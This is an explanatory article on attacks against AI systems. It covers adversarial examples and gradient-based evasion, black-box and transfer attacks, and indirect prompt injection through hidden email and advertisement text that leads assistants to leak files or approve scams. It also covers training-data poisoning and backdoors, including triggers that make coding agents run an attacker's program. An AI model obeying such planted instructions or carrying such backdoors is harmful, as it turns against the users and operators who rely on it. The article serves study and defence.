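# Attacks that compromise AI systems to harm their users or third parties

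## What it means for an AI system to be the target

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, misbehave or reveal secrets, usually harming people who rely on it. This differs from a crime in which AI is only a tool. Researchers have studied such attacks since the early 2000s, first on spam filters and network defences, then on image recognition and vehicles, and recently on assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text.

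Two email crimes show the difference between using an AI system as a tool and making it the target. In the first, a criminal asks a chatbot to write a convincing message from a bank's fraud department, then sends it to ten thousand people. This is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. In the second, the criminal emails a single office worker whose mail program includes an AI assistant. The message ends with instructions, in white text on a white background, to find recent contracts and forward them to an outside address. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant processes the hidden text along with everything else, acts on it as if the worker had typed it, and sends the files without the worker clicking on anything.

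An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction, a text or an action. An AI system is the model together with its data, software, tools, sensors and permissions. People often confuse the two. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, point out that ChatGPT is a software system built around a language model, with added input processing, safety checks and output formatting. In the office worker's case, the model alone could not have forwarded the contracts, because it only produced text. The system around it sent them, using its access to a mailbox and its permission to send email.

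An attacker compromises an AI system by making it act against the purposes of the operator who runs it or the users who rely on it, or by making it reveal what it should keep secret. A third party is someone who is harmed but neither runs nor relies on the system, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car or a client whose home address appears in stolen contracts. (Security writers also use "third party" for an outside attacker.) An attack on AI is one that compromises an AI system, whereas an attack with AI uses the system as a tool.

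### Where the distinction comes from

By the mid-2000s, network defenders were trying out machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, to tell normal traffic from break-ins. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what an adversary could do to the learning system. They reserved the word "attack" for actions that target this system and called a break-in to the computer it protects an "intrusion".

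Their formal description of learning also shows where the openings lie. A learner receives training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), each consisting of an event xᵢ and its correct label yᵢ, for instance "normal" or "intrusion". From a family F of possible rules it picks the one with the smallest total error on those examples:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss function, which is zero when the rule gives the right label and typically positive otherwise. The chosen rule f* then judges new events. Researchers using this method commonly assume that future events will resemble the training examples, but an adversary has a strong incentive to make that assumption false. An adversary who can tamper with the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) can steer the minimisation towards a bad rule, which Barreno and colleagues call a causative attack. An adversary without that access can still probe f* for an event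 it misjudges, which they call an exploratory attack. They also noted that a learner which keeps training on new data gives an adversary a chance to shift the rule gradually, and that such attacks may be hard to notice.

Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, brought the subject to policymakers and defined an AI attack as purposeful manipulation meant to make an AI system malfunction. Comiter's main argument was that ordinary cyberattacks mostly exploit mistakes by programmers or users, which can be fixed once found, while AI attacks exploit the way algorithms learn patterns from data, so even a system built without errors is open to them. The attacker may not even need a computer, since a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can be enough to mislead a model that reads road signs. Comiter's argument has held up fairly well. Modern cryptography often has proofs of security, but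 Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found none for the widely used learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Comiter's definition is too narrow in one respect, though. A model that recites a private phone number from its training data may be working normally, but the person whose number it is has still lost some privacy. The second half of the definition of compromise, about secrets, covers such cases.

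Criminologists have made the same division. Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Their examples of crimes with AI include a fraud in March 2019, in which criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000 from a subsidiary of a British energy company. Their examples of crimes against AI include poisoned training data and a 3D-printed turtle that a vision system classified as a rifle. In crimes by AI, the system acts as an intermediary, as when an artists' shopping bot bought illegal drugs on the dark web in 2015. That bot raises questions about liability, but it was not a target, because nobody had subverted it.

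*Inteligência Artificial e Crime* (2026), an article published in Portuguese, uses "against" in a limited sense. A note excludes crimes against AI as a bearer of rights, which would exist only if the law gave AI legal status. The office worker was the victim of the attack that targeted the assistant. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, finds these categories useful but complains that much of the literature still treats AI mainly as a tool that people use.

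Computer scientists use "Adversarial AI" for attacks on AI and "Offensive AI" for attacks that use AI. Schröer and colleagues found that both academic papers and newspaper articles confuse the two terms. Neither term implies that the attacker is a criminal, since defenders use the same techniques to test their own products. An attacker may use AI, compromise AI, do neither, or do both by using one AI against another.

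| | The attacker compromises an AI system | The attacker compromises no AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses no AI | A criminal types hidden instructions into an email, and the recipient's assistant leaks files. | A caller posing as the IT department talks a clerk into giving up a password. |
| The attacker uses AI | A language model writes one hidden instruction after another until an assistant leaks files. | A chatbot writes a phishing email. |

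The left-hand column covers all attacks on AI, whatever tools the attacker used. All five regions of Schröer and colleagues' Venn diagram fit the table, four of them in this column. Three of those four separate attacks on a model from attacks on the ordinary software around it, or attacks that use simple rules of thumb from attacks that use AI. The fourth covers AI tools that break into the software of an AI system. The fifth region, which covers AI used against people or against systems without AI, belongs in the right-hand column.

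The security company Sophos uses a similar distinction in its scheme for sorting incoming incidents. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI because they call for different defences. Malicious use largely increases the volume and variety of phishing, much of which existing filters may still catch. Malicious targeting is a problem of trust and suppliers, which careful design and company policy address better than filters do. A threefold or fourfold rise in "AI incidents" is misleading if the count combines phishing emails written by a chatbot with a coding assistant that installed a malicious software component.

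Yet Sophos' own categories do not follow this distinction consistently. Its "targeting" half includes fake downloads of popular AI programs, in which someone searching for a chatbot installs password-stealing software instead. The AI system is only bait. Its "use" half includes the hijacking of a company's language-model workflow to pass malicious content to users, which clearly turns an AI system against the people it serves. The labels are good enough for triage but less good for counting incidents, where it helps to ask what happened in each one.

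### Three questions for any case

**Did someone turn the system from its proper purpose?** This question separates attacks from both accidents and misuse. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, whom its software had failed to recognise. Comiter remarks that an attack would have looked the same, but this was an accident because there was no attacker. The NIST taxonomy also leaves out flaws that cause failures by themselves. The phishing chatbot is also excluded if it wrote the email on request. If the criminal first had to use a jailbreak to get past its safety rules, the chatbot served the user's purpose but not the operator's, and the answer depends on whose purpose counts.

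For an AI system to count as the target, the harm must result from the change in its behaviour. A simple test is whether the harm would have happened without the manipulation. Without the hidden lines, the mail assistant would have summarised the morning's mail and the contracts would have stayed where they were. If an intruder breaks into a company's server and copies the payroll from a disk that also holds a language model, the attack fails this test, because the model did nothing differently and the intruder could have copied the payroll from a server without one. The fake chatbot download also fails.

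Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompting attacks, in which the person using the model is the attacker, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process for somebody else. In many indirect attacks, the person harmed is the user. Other attacks on AI systems may harm only the operator, as when a competitor queries a model enough times to build a copy of it.

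Comiter gives the most awkward example for this last question. Researchers have made patterned glasses that badly degrade face recognition. A kidnapper could wear them to get past police cameras, which would endanger the public, but a Uighur in Xinjiang could also wear them to escape the Chinese state's surveillance and avoid persecution. Both would compromise the system in the same technical sense, because both would make it work against those who run it. Whether the attack was wrong is a separate judgement that does not follow from the definition of compromise.

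### What an attacker can break

Computer security has long sorted harms by three properties. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means data and systems remain as they should be and systems work as they should. Availability means people can use a system when they need it. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), a text for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, defines crimes "against the machine" as offences against these three properties of data, systems and networks.

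In ordinary computing, violating integrity usually means altering a file or a program. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation in AI as forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. An attacker can therefore violate a malware detector's integrity without altering any of its files, by writing a malicious program that the detector classes as harmless.

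An AI system loses availability when its service stops or slows down. Schröer and colleagues cite MathGPT, a language-model tool that suffered a denial of service when it produced infinite loops in the programming language Python. Barreno and colleagues take a broader view, in which a learner also becomes unavailable when it produces so many false positives and false negatives that nobody can use it. An administrator will soon want to turn off an intrusion detector that keeps blocking legitimate web connections. Comiter describes the same tactic against a camera alarm. The attacker makes it report stray cats and swaying trees as burglars until the owner shuts it down, and a real burglary then goes undetected.

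Machine learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where the rest of the security field says "confidentiality", and Vassilev and colleagues follow this usage while acknowledging the difference. They use the term for two kinds of loss. The first is theft of the model's own secrets, such as its internal parameters, or weights, which hurts the developer, who may have spent a fortune to obtain them. The second is a leak of information about people, either from the training data or from documents the system can consult. A leak of medical records, for example, hurts patients who may never have heard of the model.

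For generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, the NIST taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs. Jailbreaks fall under this goal. The other three goals often occur together in one incident. For example, the mail assistant lost its integrity when it acted on the hidden lines, and confidentiality was lost within seconds.

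### What an attacker knows

How dangerous an attack is depends partly on how much the attacker must find out beforehand. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. Few real attackers are so well informed, but researchers study the case because a defence that survives it should survive weaker adversaries too. In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing of the internals and can at most submit queries and look at the answers, as any customer could. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks the most practical. Between the two lies a range of grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters. (Engineers also call a neural network a "black box" because nobody can easily read its workings. That is a statement about the model and has no bearing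 on what an attacker knows.)

Keeping an AI system's workings secret protects it less than one might hope, because attackers can learn from its responses. Each time a system answers "request denied", it reveals something about the boundary it draws between permitted and forbidden inputs. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as is standard practice in security, that an adversary knows the learning algorithm. Such an adversary might need only a few well-chosen probes, while one who has no idea what sort of boundary the system draws might need a number proportional to the whole space of possible inputs. Schröer and colleagues report that researchers did something similar to a malware detector from the security company Kaspersky. Through black-box access, the researchers queried the detector for its verdicts, used the answers to build a stand-in model they could study freely, and developed malicious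 files against the stand-in.

Training data can be just as hard to hide. Comiter imagines an air force that trains a model to identify enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. Even if the air force encrypts the data and never suffers a breach, the enemy can build a very similar dataset from its own aircraft and use it to design its deception.

### Where an attacker gets in

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker can change, which is separate from what the attacker knows. The kinds of control they list apply at different stages in the life of a product like the mail assistant, from its training to the moment it acts.

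An attacker can compromise an AI system by planting material in the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. Developers of large models gather text and images from across the internet, and some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. One kind of data poisoning leaves a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. This normally requires more of the attacker than other attacks do, because the attacker must both influence the training and later get the trigger into the finished model's input. Attackers can also offer a ready-made model that already contains the backdoor. This can work because many companies build on models that somebody else trained.

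Once a model is deployed, attackers can tamper with its inputs. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, sound recording or road sign, without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it may seem much like the original to a person.

Language models have a vulnerability that older systems lack. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of their weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an incoming email all arrive as one continuous text, and nothing in the format marks the email as data rather than instructions. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name. Schröer and colleagues give a mild example in which a developer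 has told an email assistant to summarise messages and answer politely, and an incoming message asks it to add the previous three emails to the summary. The request breaks no rule the developer wrote down. An attacker who can edit a web page or document that the system will later retrieve has what the taxonomy calls resource control, and doesn't need an account on the system.

Attackers can also target the software around a model. AI products depend on code libraries, plug-ins and storage like any other program, and an attacker who alters the source code of the training software, even something as obscure as its random number generator, can corrupt the resulting model. Sources differ on whether to count attacks on this software as attacks on AI. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform underneath an AI system to traditional cybersecurity and concentrate on those that exploit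 learning from data. Schröer and colleagues count flaws in AI-specific libraries such as TensorFlow as part of the security of AI systems, and advise developers to deal with such ordinary weaknesses first. The wider view suits a study of harm better, because a patient whose records leak through a hospital's AI assistant suffers the same harm whether the fault is in the model or in a library.

A compromised AI system does harm mostly through its outputs. A program may insert a model's text directly into a web page, or turn it into a command and run it without human review. An attacker who can shape that text can shape the page or the command. An agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser or an email account, also adds the result of each step to the model's next input. A sentence planted on a web page can therefore affect which tool the agent uses next,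 what that tool fetches, and every step afterwards.

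## Inputs altered so that a model misjudges them

Evasion requires less access than any other attack on AI, because the attacker only has to supply an input. To a model, an input is a list of numbers, or features. In a colour photograph, each feature is the brightness of red, green or blue in one pixel. The attacker starts with an input x that the model f judges correctly and whose true label is y, then looks for a change d that meets two conditions:

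f(x + d) ≠ y, and |dⱼ| ≤ e for every feature j

The first condition means that the model errs on the altered input. The second means that no feature changes by more than e, which often keeps the alteration too faint for a person to notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the common limit of 8/255 for small photographs, which is eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Researchers fix such a limit so that they can compare attacks and defences, but a criminal has no reason to stay within it.

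### Finding the worst small change

Trying every combination is hopeless. With 10,000 features, and only the choice of raising or lowering each one, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possibilities. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a shortcut that takes a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

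The loss ℓ grows as the model's scores move away from the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 for up and −1 for down. Multiplying by e moves every feature as far as the limit allows, which produces the altered input x′. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker can instead step in the direction that lowers the loss for that answer.

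A linear model shows how tiny changes to an input can reverse a detector's decision. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is positive. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a malicious item scores +0.6. The attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, from +0.6 to −0.4, so the detector lets the item through.

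The changes add up because the limit applies to each feature separately, while the score is a sum over all of them. With only 100 features of the same weight, the same attack would move the score by 0.01. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by about 0.01 even with 10,000 features, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. About half the random changes push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. A model can therefore handle grainy photos well and still fail against an attacker who knows which way to push each pixel.

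Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an input can mislead deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers, because these networks are nearly linear. They attributed this to engineers building the networks from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. Their method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by altering each number in a photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. In a test on handwritten digits, which allowed much larger changes, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence could not be used to detect the errors.

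Evidence has since contradicted the purely linear explanation. Its central assumption is that the network behaves linearly between an input and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two usually lay on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small changes still add up in deep networks, but a slope measured at the original input soon becomes inaccurate as the input is altered.

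A stronger attack therefore takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this repeated form, projected gradient descent, the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + a · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xᵗ), y)))

The superscript t counts the steps, and a is the step size, usually smaller than e. Π stands for a correction that moves any feature more than e from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better.

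Salvatore and colleagues attribute the persistence of adversarial examples to geometry. They generated images that a network confidently assigned to a class such as "cat" and measured in how many independent directions these images varied. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The region of images that the network classifies as "cat" fills so much of the space of possible images that any photograph of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attack better. This evidence is correlational, and the supporting mathematics covers only a simplified shape, but the explanation fits the fact that a tiny change to an image can usually make a network assign it to almost any class.

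### Attacking without seeing inside

The gradient requires the model's internal weights, which an outsider rarely has. Attackers have two ways round this.

One way to find an altered input that a model misjudges is to query the model repeatedly. If the model returns a score, the attacker can make many slight changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired verdict and move it step by step towards the input they want misjudged, discarding every step that changes the verdict. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An operator can make this harder by limiting queries or by watching for long runs of near-identical inputs.

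The other way is transfer, which may need no queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its weights to calculate adversarial examples, and sends them to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, but the examples are less effective than ones made directly on the target. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on one digit-recognition model and tested them on another, the second misread 40.9% of them, less than half its error rate under direct attack.

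### Evasion of security tools

Spam filters were among the first targets. In 2004 researchers showed that small changes to a message could get it past the linear filters of the time, and spammers have long used deliberate misspellings and digits in place of letters. Schröer and colleagues describe an arms race in which operators update the filter when spam gets through, and spammers change their wording when the filter blocks it. When the filter fails, the harm falls on the person who opens the message, who might, for example, type a password into a fake bank page.

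Attackers use similar tricks against detectors that examine the web pages themselves. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector that passed doubtful pages to human analysts. Among 4,600 pages that the image model had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, and none had used gradients. The sample would have missed any page that fooled the model completely, because the model would not have marked it as uncertain.

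Fraudsters have also tried to fool face recognition. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts that used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The fraudsters wanted to claim unemployment benefits, so the loss fell on public funds.

Malware detectors are harder to evade by small numerical changes because the altered file must still run and do its damage, so an attacker can't change its bytes as freely as the pixels of an image. Researchers have nevertheless evaded several commercial products. In 2019 they found a universal bypass for the detector of the security company Cylance, a single alteration that works on many different files. The attack on Kaspersky's detector, mentioned earlier, was developed on a substitute model and then transferred to the real one. Another team trained a substitute for the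 email protection system of the company Proofpoint and used what they learned to get past the original.

These cases appear in ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) recommends ATLAS for its grounding in real-world scenarios. The products in these cases were real, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, the cases were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild. If criminals had used the same methods, the victims would have been the customers who relied on the detector and anyone whose data was on those customers' computers.

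Companies now also use language models as screeners, and attackers can write messages to these models, which is simpler than calculating a perturbation. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text meant for an AI system that reviews advertisements, with a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and an instruction to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 such attempts on the page, hidden in different ways, presumably so that at least one would get through. The attack would have harmed shoppers if it had worked, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a deployed ad reviewer, so the page is evidence only of intent.

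A language model that screens program code or incoming email is vulnerable in the same way, because the person under suspicion writes the text it reads. A mistaken approval would harm the developer who installs the code or the employee who trusts the message. In all these cases, the loss of money or data falls on someone other than the detector's maker, whose reputation suffers somewhat.

### Training on attacks

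The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers. Instead of minimising the total loss on the training examples as they are, adversarial training minimises it after an attacker has done their worst to each one:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ max over d of ℓ(f(xᵢ + d), yᵢ)

The maximum runs over all changes d within the limit e. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. With three steps per example, a common choice, training takes roughly four times as many gradient calculations as usual.

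In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit reader on adversarial examples and cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as the linear example would suggest, since random changes tend to cancel out. Three years later, a model that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples reached 46% accuracy under strong attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

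The best figure on CIFAR-10 is now much higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust got 75.28% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes limited to 8/255. On unaltered pictures it got 93.6% right, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, which amounts to 64 mistakes per thousand pictures instead of 5.

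Robust models lose more accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ten most robust models averaged 77.9% accuracy on unaltered images, 13 points below the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. A company that faces few attackers may reasonably choose an ordinary model, since its users would encounter a robust model's extra errors every day.

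The accuracy under attack is also an upper limit, because it counts the images on which known attacks failed, and a better attack can only lower it. Better attacks have often done so. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that broke 13 published defences, both by tailoring attacks to each defence. Adversarial training has withstood such attacks better than most defences.

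Even so, a model that withstands small changes does not necessarily judge images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four models agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forces an average near 50%, because whenever a person chooses, one model of the pair must disagree with them. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who ignores the limit e still has many ways to make a robust model misjudge an image.

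### Proving that no small change works

Certified robustness relies on a certificate, which is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated distance can alter the model's answer. Unlike testing, the proof also covers changes that no attacker has thought of yet.

One method controls the Lipschitz constant K, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. Distance is measured as the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all features. For a detector with a single score, the certified distance is the absolute value of the score divided by K. In the linear example, K is 1 because the 10,000 weights of size 0.01 together have a length of 1. The item's score was 0.6, so the certificate covers every change shorter than 0.6. It didn't cover the attack, which had a length of 1.0. If the attacker had changed each feature by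 only 0.005, the length would have been 0.5 and the alarm would have stayed on.

A deep network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its layers. In an ordinary network, that product is too large to give a useful certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers instead build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, then train the network to keep its highest score well above the second highest. A single run of the model then produces the certificate. The certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector judges a malicious file harmless, the certificate guarantees only that it will judge similar files harmless too.

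In randomized smoothing, another certification method, the operator adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the majority answer. The larger the majority, the greater the certified distance. The method works with any model, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and running the model so many times is slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

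*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for Lipschitz networks and scales the method up to models with one to two billion parameters. The table shows these results beside tested results for adversarial training.

| Model | Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy with an attacker | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model in Bunzel | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3%, tested | 8/255 per feature |
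| Swin-L, in Reznik and colleagues | ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3%, tested | 4/255 per feature |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7%, proved | 36/255 in total |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2%, proved | 36/255 in total |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4%, proved | 1 in total |

On CIFAR-10 the proved figure is better than the tested one, but the limits on the attacker's changes are very different. A total length of 36/255 allows a noticeable change to one feature or a tiny change to all of them. Spread evenly over the 150,528 features of a typical ImageNet input, it changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness step. The adversarially trained Swin-L was tested against changes of four steps. For now, proof is available only against much weaker attackers, and on ImageNet it reduces ordinary accuracy far more than adversarial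 training does.

Such certificates are also unavailable, at useful distances, for language models, which now do much of the screening. These models use attention, a mechanism that multiplies parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with certificates comparable to those of older image networks.

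Both defences assume that the change to the input is small, which is a further problem for security tools. Cropping a bank's logo changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and a paragraph added to an advertisement cannot be meaningfully measured in brightness steps. A phishing detector could have a valid certificate for every page it examines and still miss the blurred and cropped pages that the analysts found.

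## Corrupted training data, hidden triggers and false memories

Data poisoning can harm anyone who later uses the system. It lasts longer than an adversarial example, which affects a model only while someone feeds it that input. Attackers can poison a system's training data as well as the documents and notes it consults.

Poisoned examples add terms of their own to the total loss that training minimises:

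f* = argmin over f in F of [ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(pⱼ), qⱼ) ]

The first sum covers the clean examples, and the second covers the attacker's, each of which pairs an input pⱼ with the answer qⱼ the attacker wants. The training procedure treats both sums alike. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the answer is the next token, a word or part of a word. The "correct" answer is whatever the author wrote next, so anyone whose web page is in the training data supplies answers as well as inputs.

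Some attackers only want to make the model worse. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the labels on training examples and accuracy falls across the board. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupt, then compared the pairs on clean text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

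Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Because the damage depends on that share, a developer can dilute this poison by adding clean text. The constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so extrapolating the law to a large commercial model is risky.

Other attackers want to change only one answer. They might plant articles falsely claiming that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. Anyone who asks about the drug may then get the false answer.

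A backdoor is more selective still, because the chosen behaviour appears only with a trigger. Its designer wants two conditions to hold together:

f(x) = f₀(x) for ordinary inputs x, and f(t(x)) = b when the trigger is present

Here f₀ is the model that clean data would have produced, t(x) is the input with the trigger added, and b is the attacker's chosen behaviour. The first condition lets the backdoor pass ordinary tests. Researchers measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does b. In practice both conditions hold only approximately.

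### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker must control some percentage of its training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and extra runs with half and double the clean text.

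Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents but failed with 100. By the end of training with 250 documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to mean visibly broken text.

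The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed number with a fixed share of 0.1%, a figure common in earlier research. The last row is a hypothetical larger model.

| Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
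| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

If attackers need only a fixed number of poisoned documents, their workload stays the same as training data grows, while the developer collects text from more places where someone could plant them. If they needed a fixed share of the data instead, their workload would grow in proportion to it, and the largest models would be the safest.

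Clean text probably fails to dilute a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger, and so rarely contradicts the planted rule. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text did weaken this backdoor, though slowly.

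The study was limited to models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the team did not check whether the pretraining backdoors survived the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Making a model produce gibberish is also a fairly mild harm. An attacker could put the trigger on a website to disrupt assistants that read it, but that would not steal users' passwords. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

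### Backdoors that run commands, and false medical claims

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a far more harmful behaviour, in which an agent that types commands into a computer downloads and runs a program from the attacker's web address. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. One of their triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A user at that company might type such a path during normal work, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's machine.

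With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered requests, and the rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. The agent never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary requests, and its scores on standard tests matched those of an unpoisoned model. Larger models were more vulnerable. The 32-attempt rate for the smallest model was only 13.1%. Poison written as ordinary prose, such as a technical note describing the rule, worked much better than sample conversations showing an agent obeying it.

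Planting 250 documents failed in all five settings that Hu and colleagues tried. The comparison with the earlier study is inexact, because these documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text as the 250 that had produced gibberish. Even so, the 92.7% result took roughly 500,000 documents. With 50,000 documents and a rare character string as the trigger, single runs gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes. These results are too erratic to show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters more here. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a backdoor that runs commands seems to need far more.

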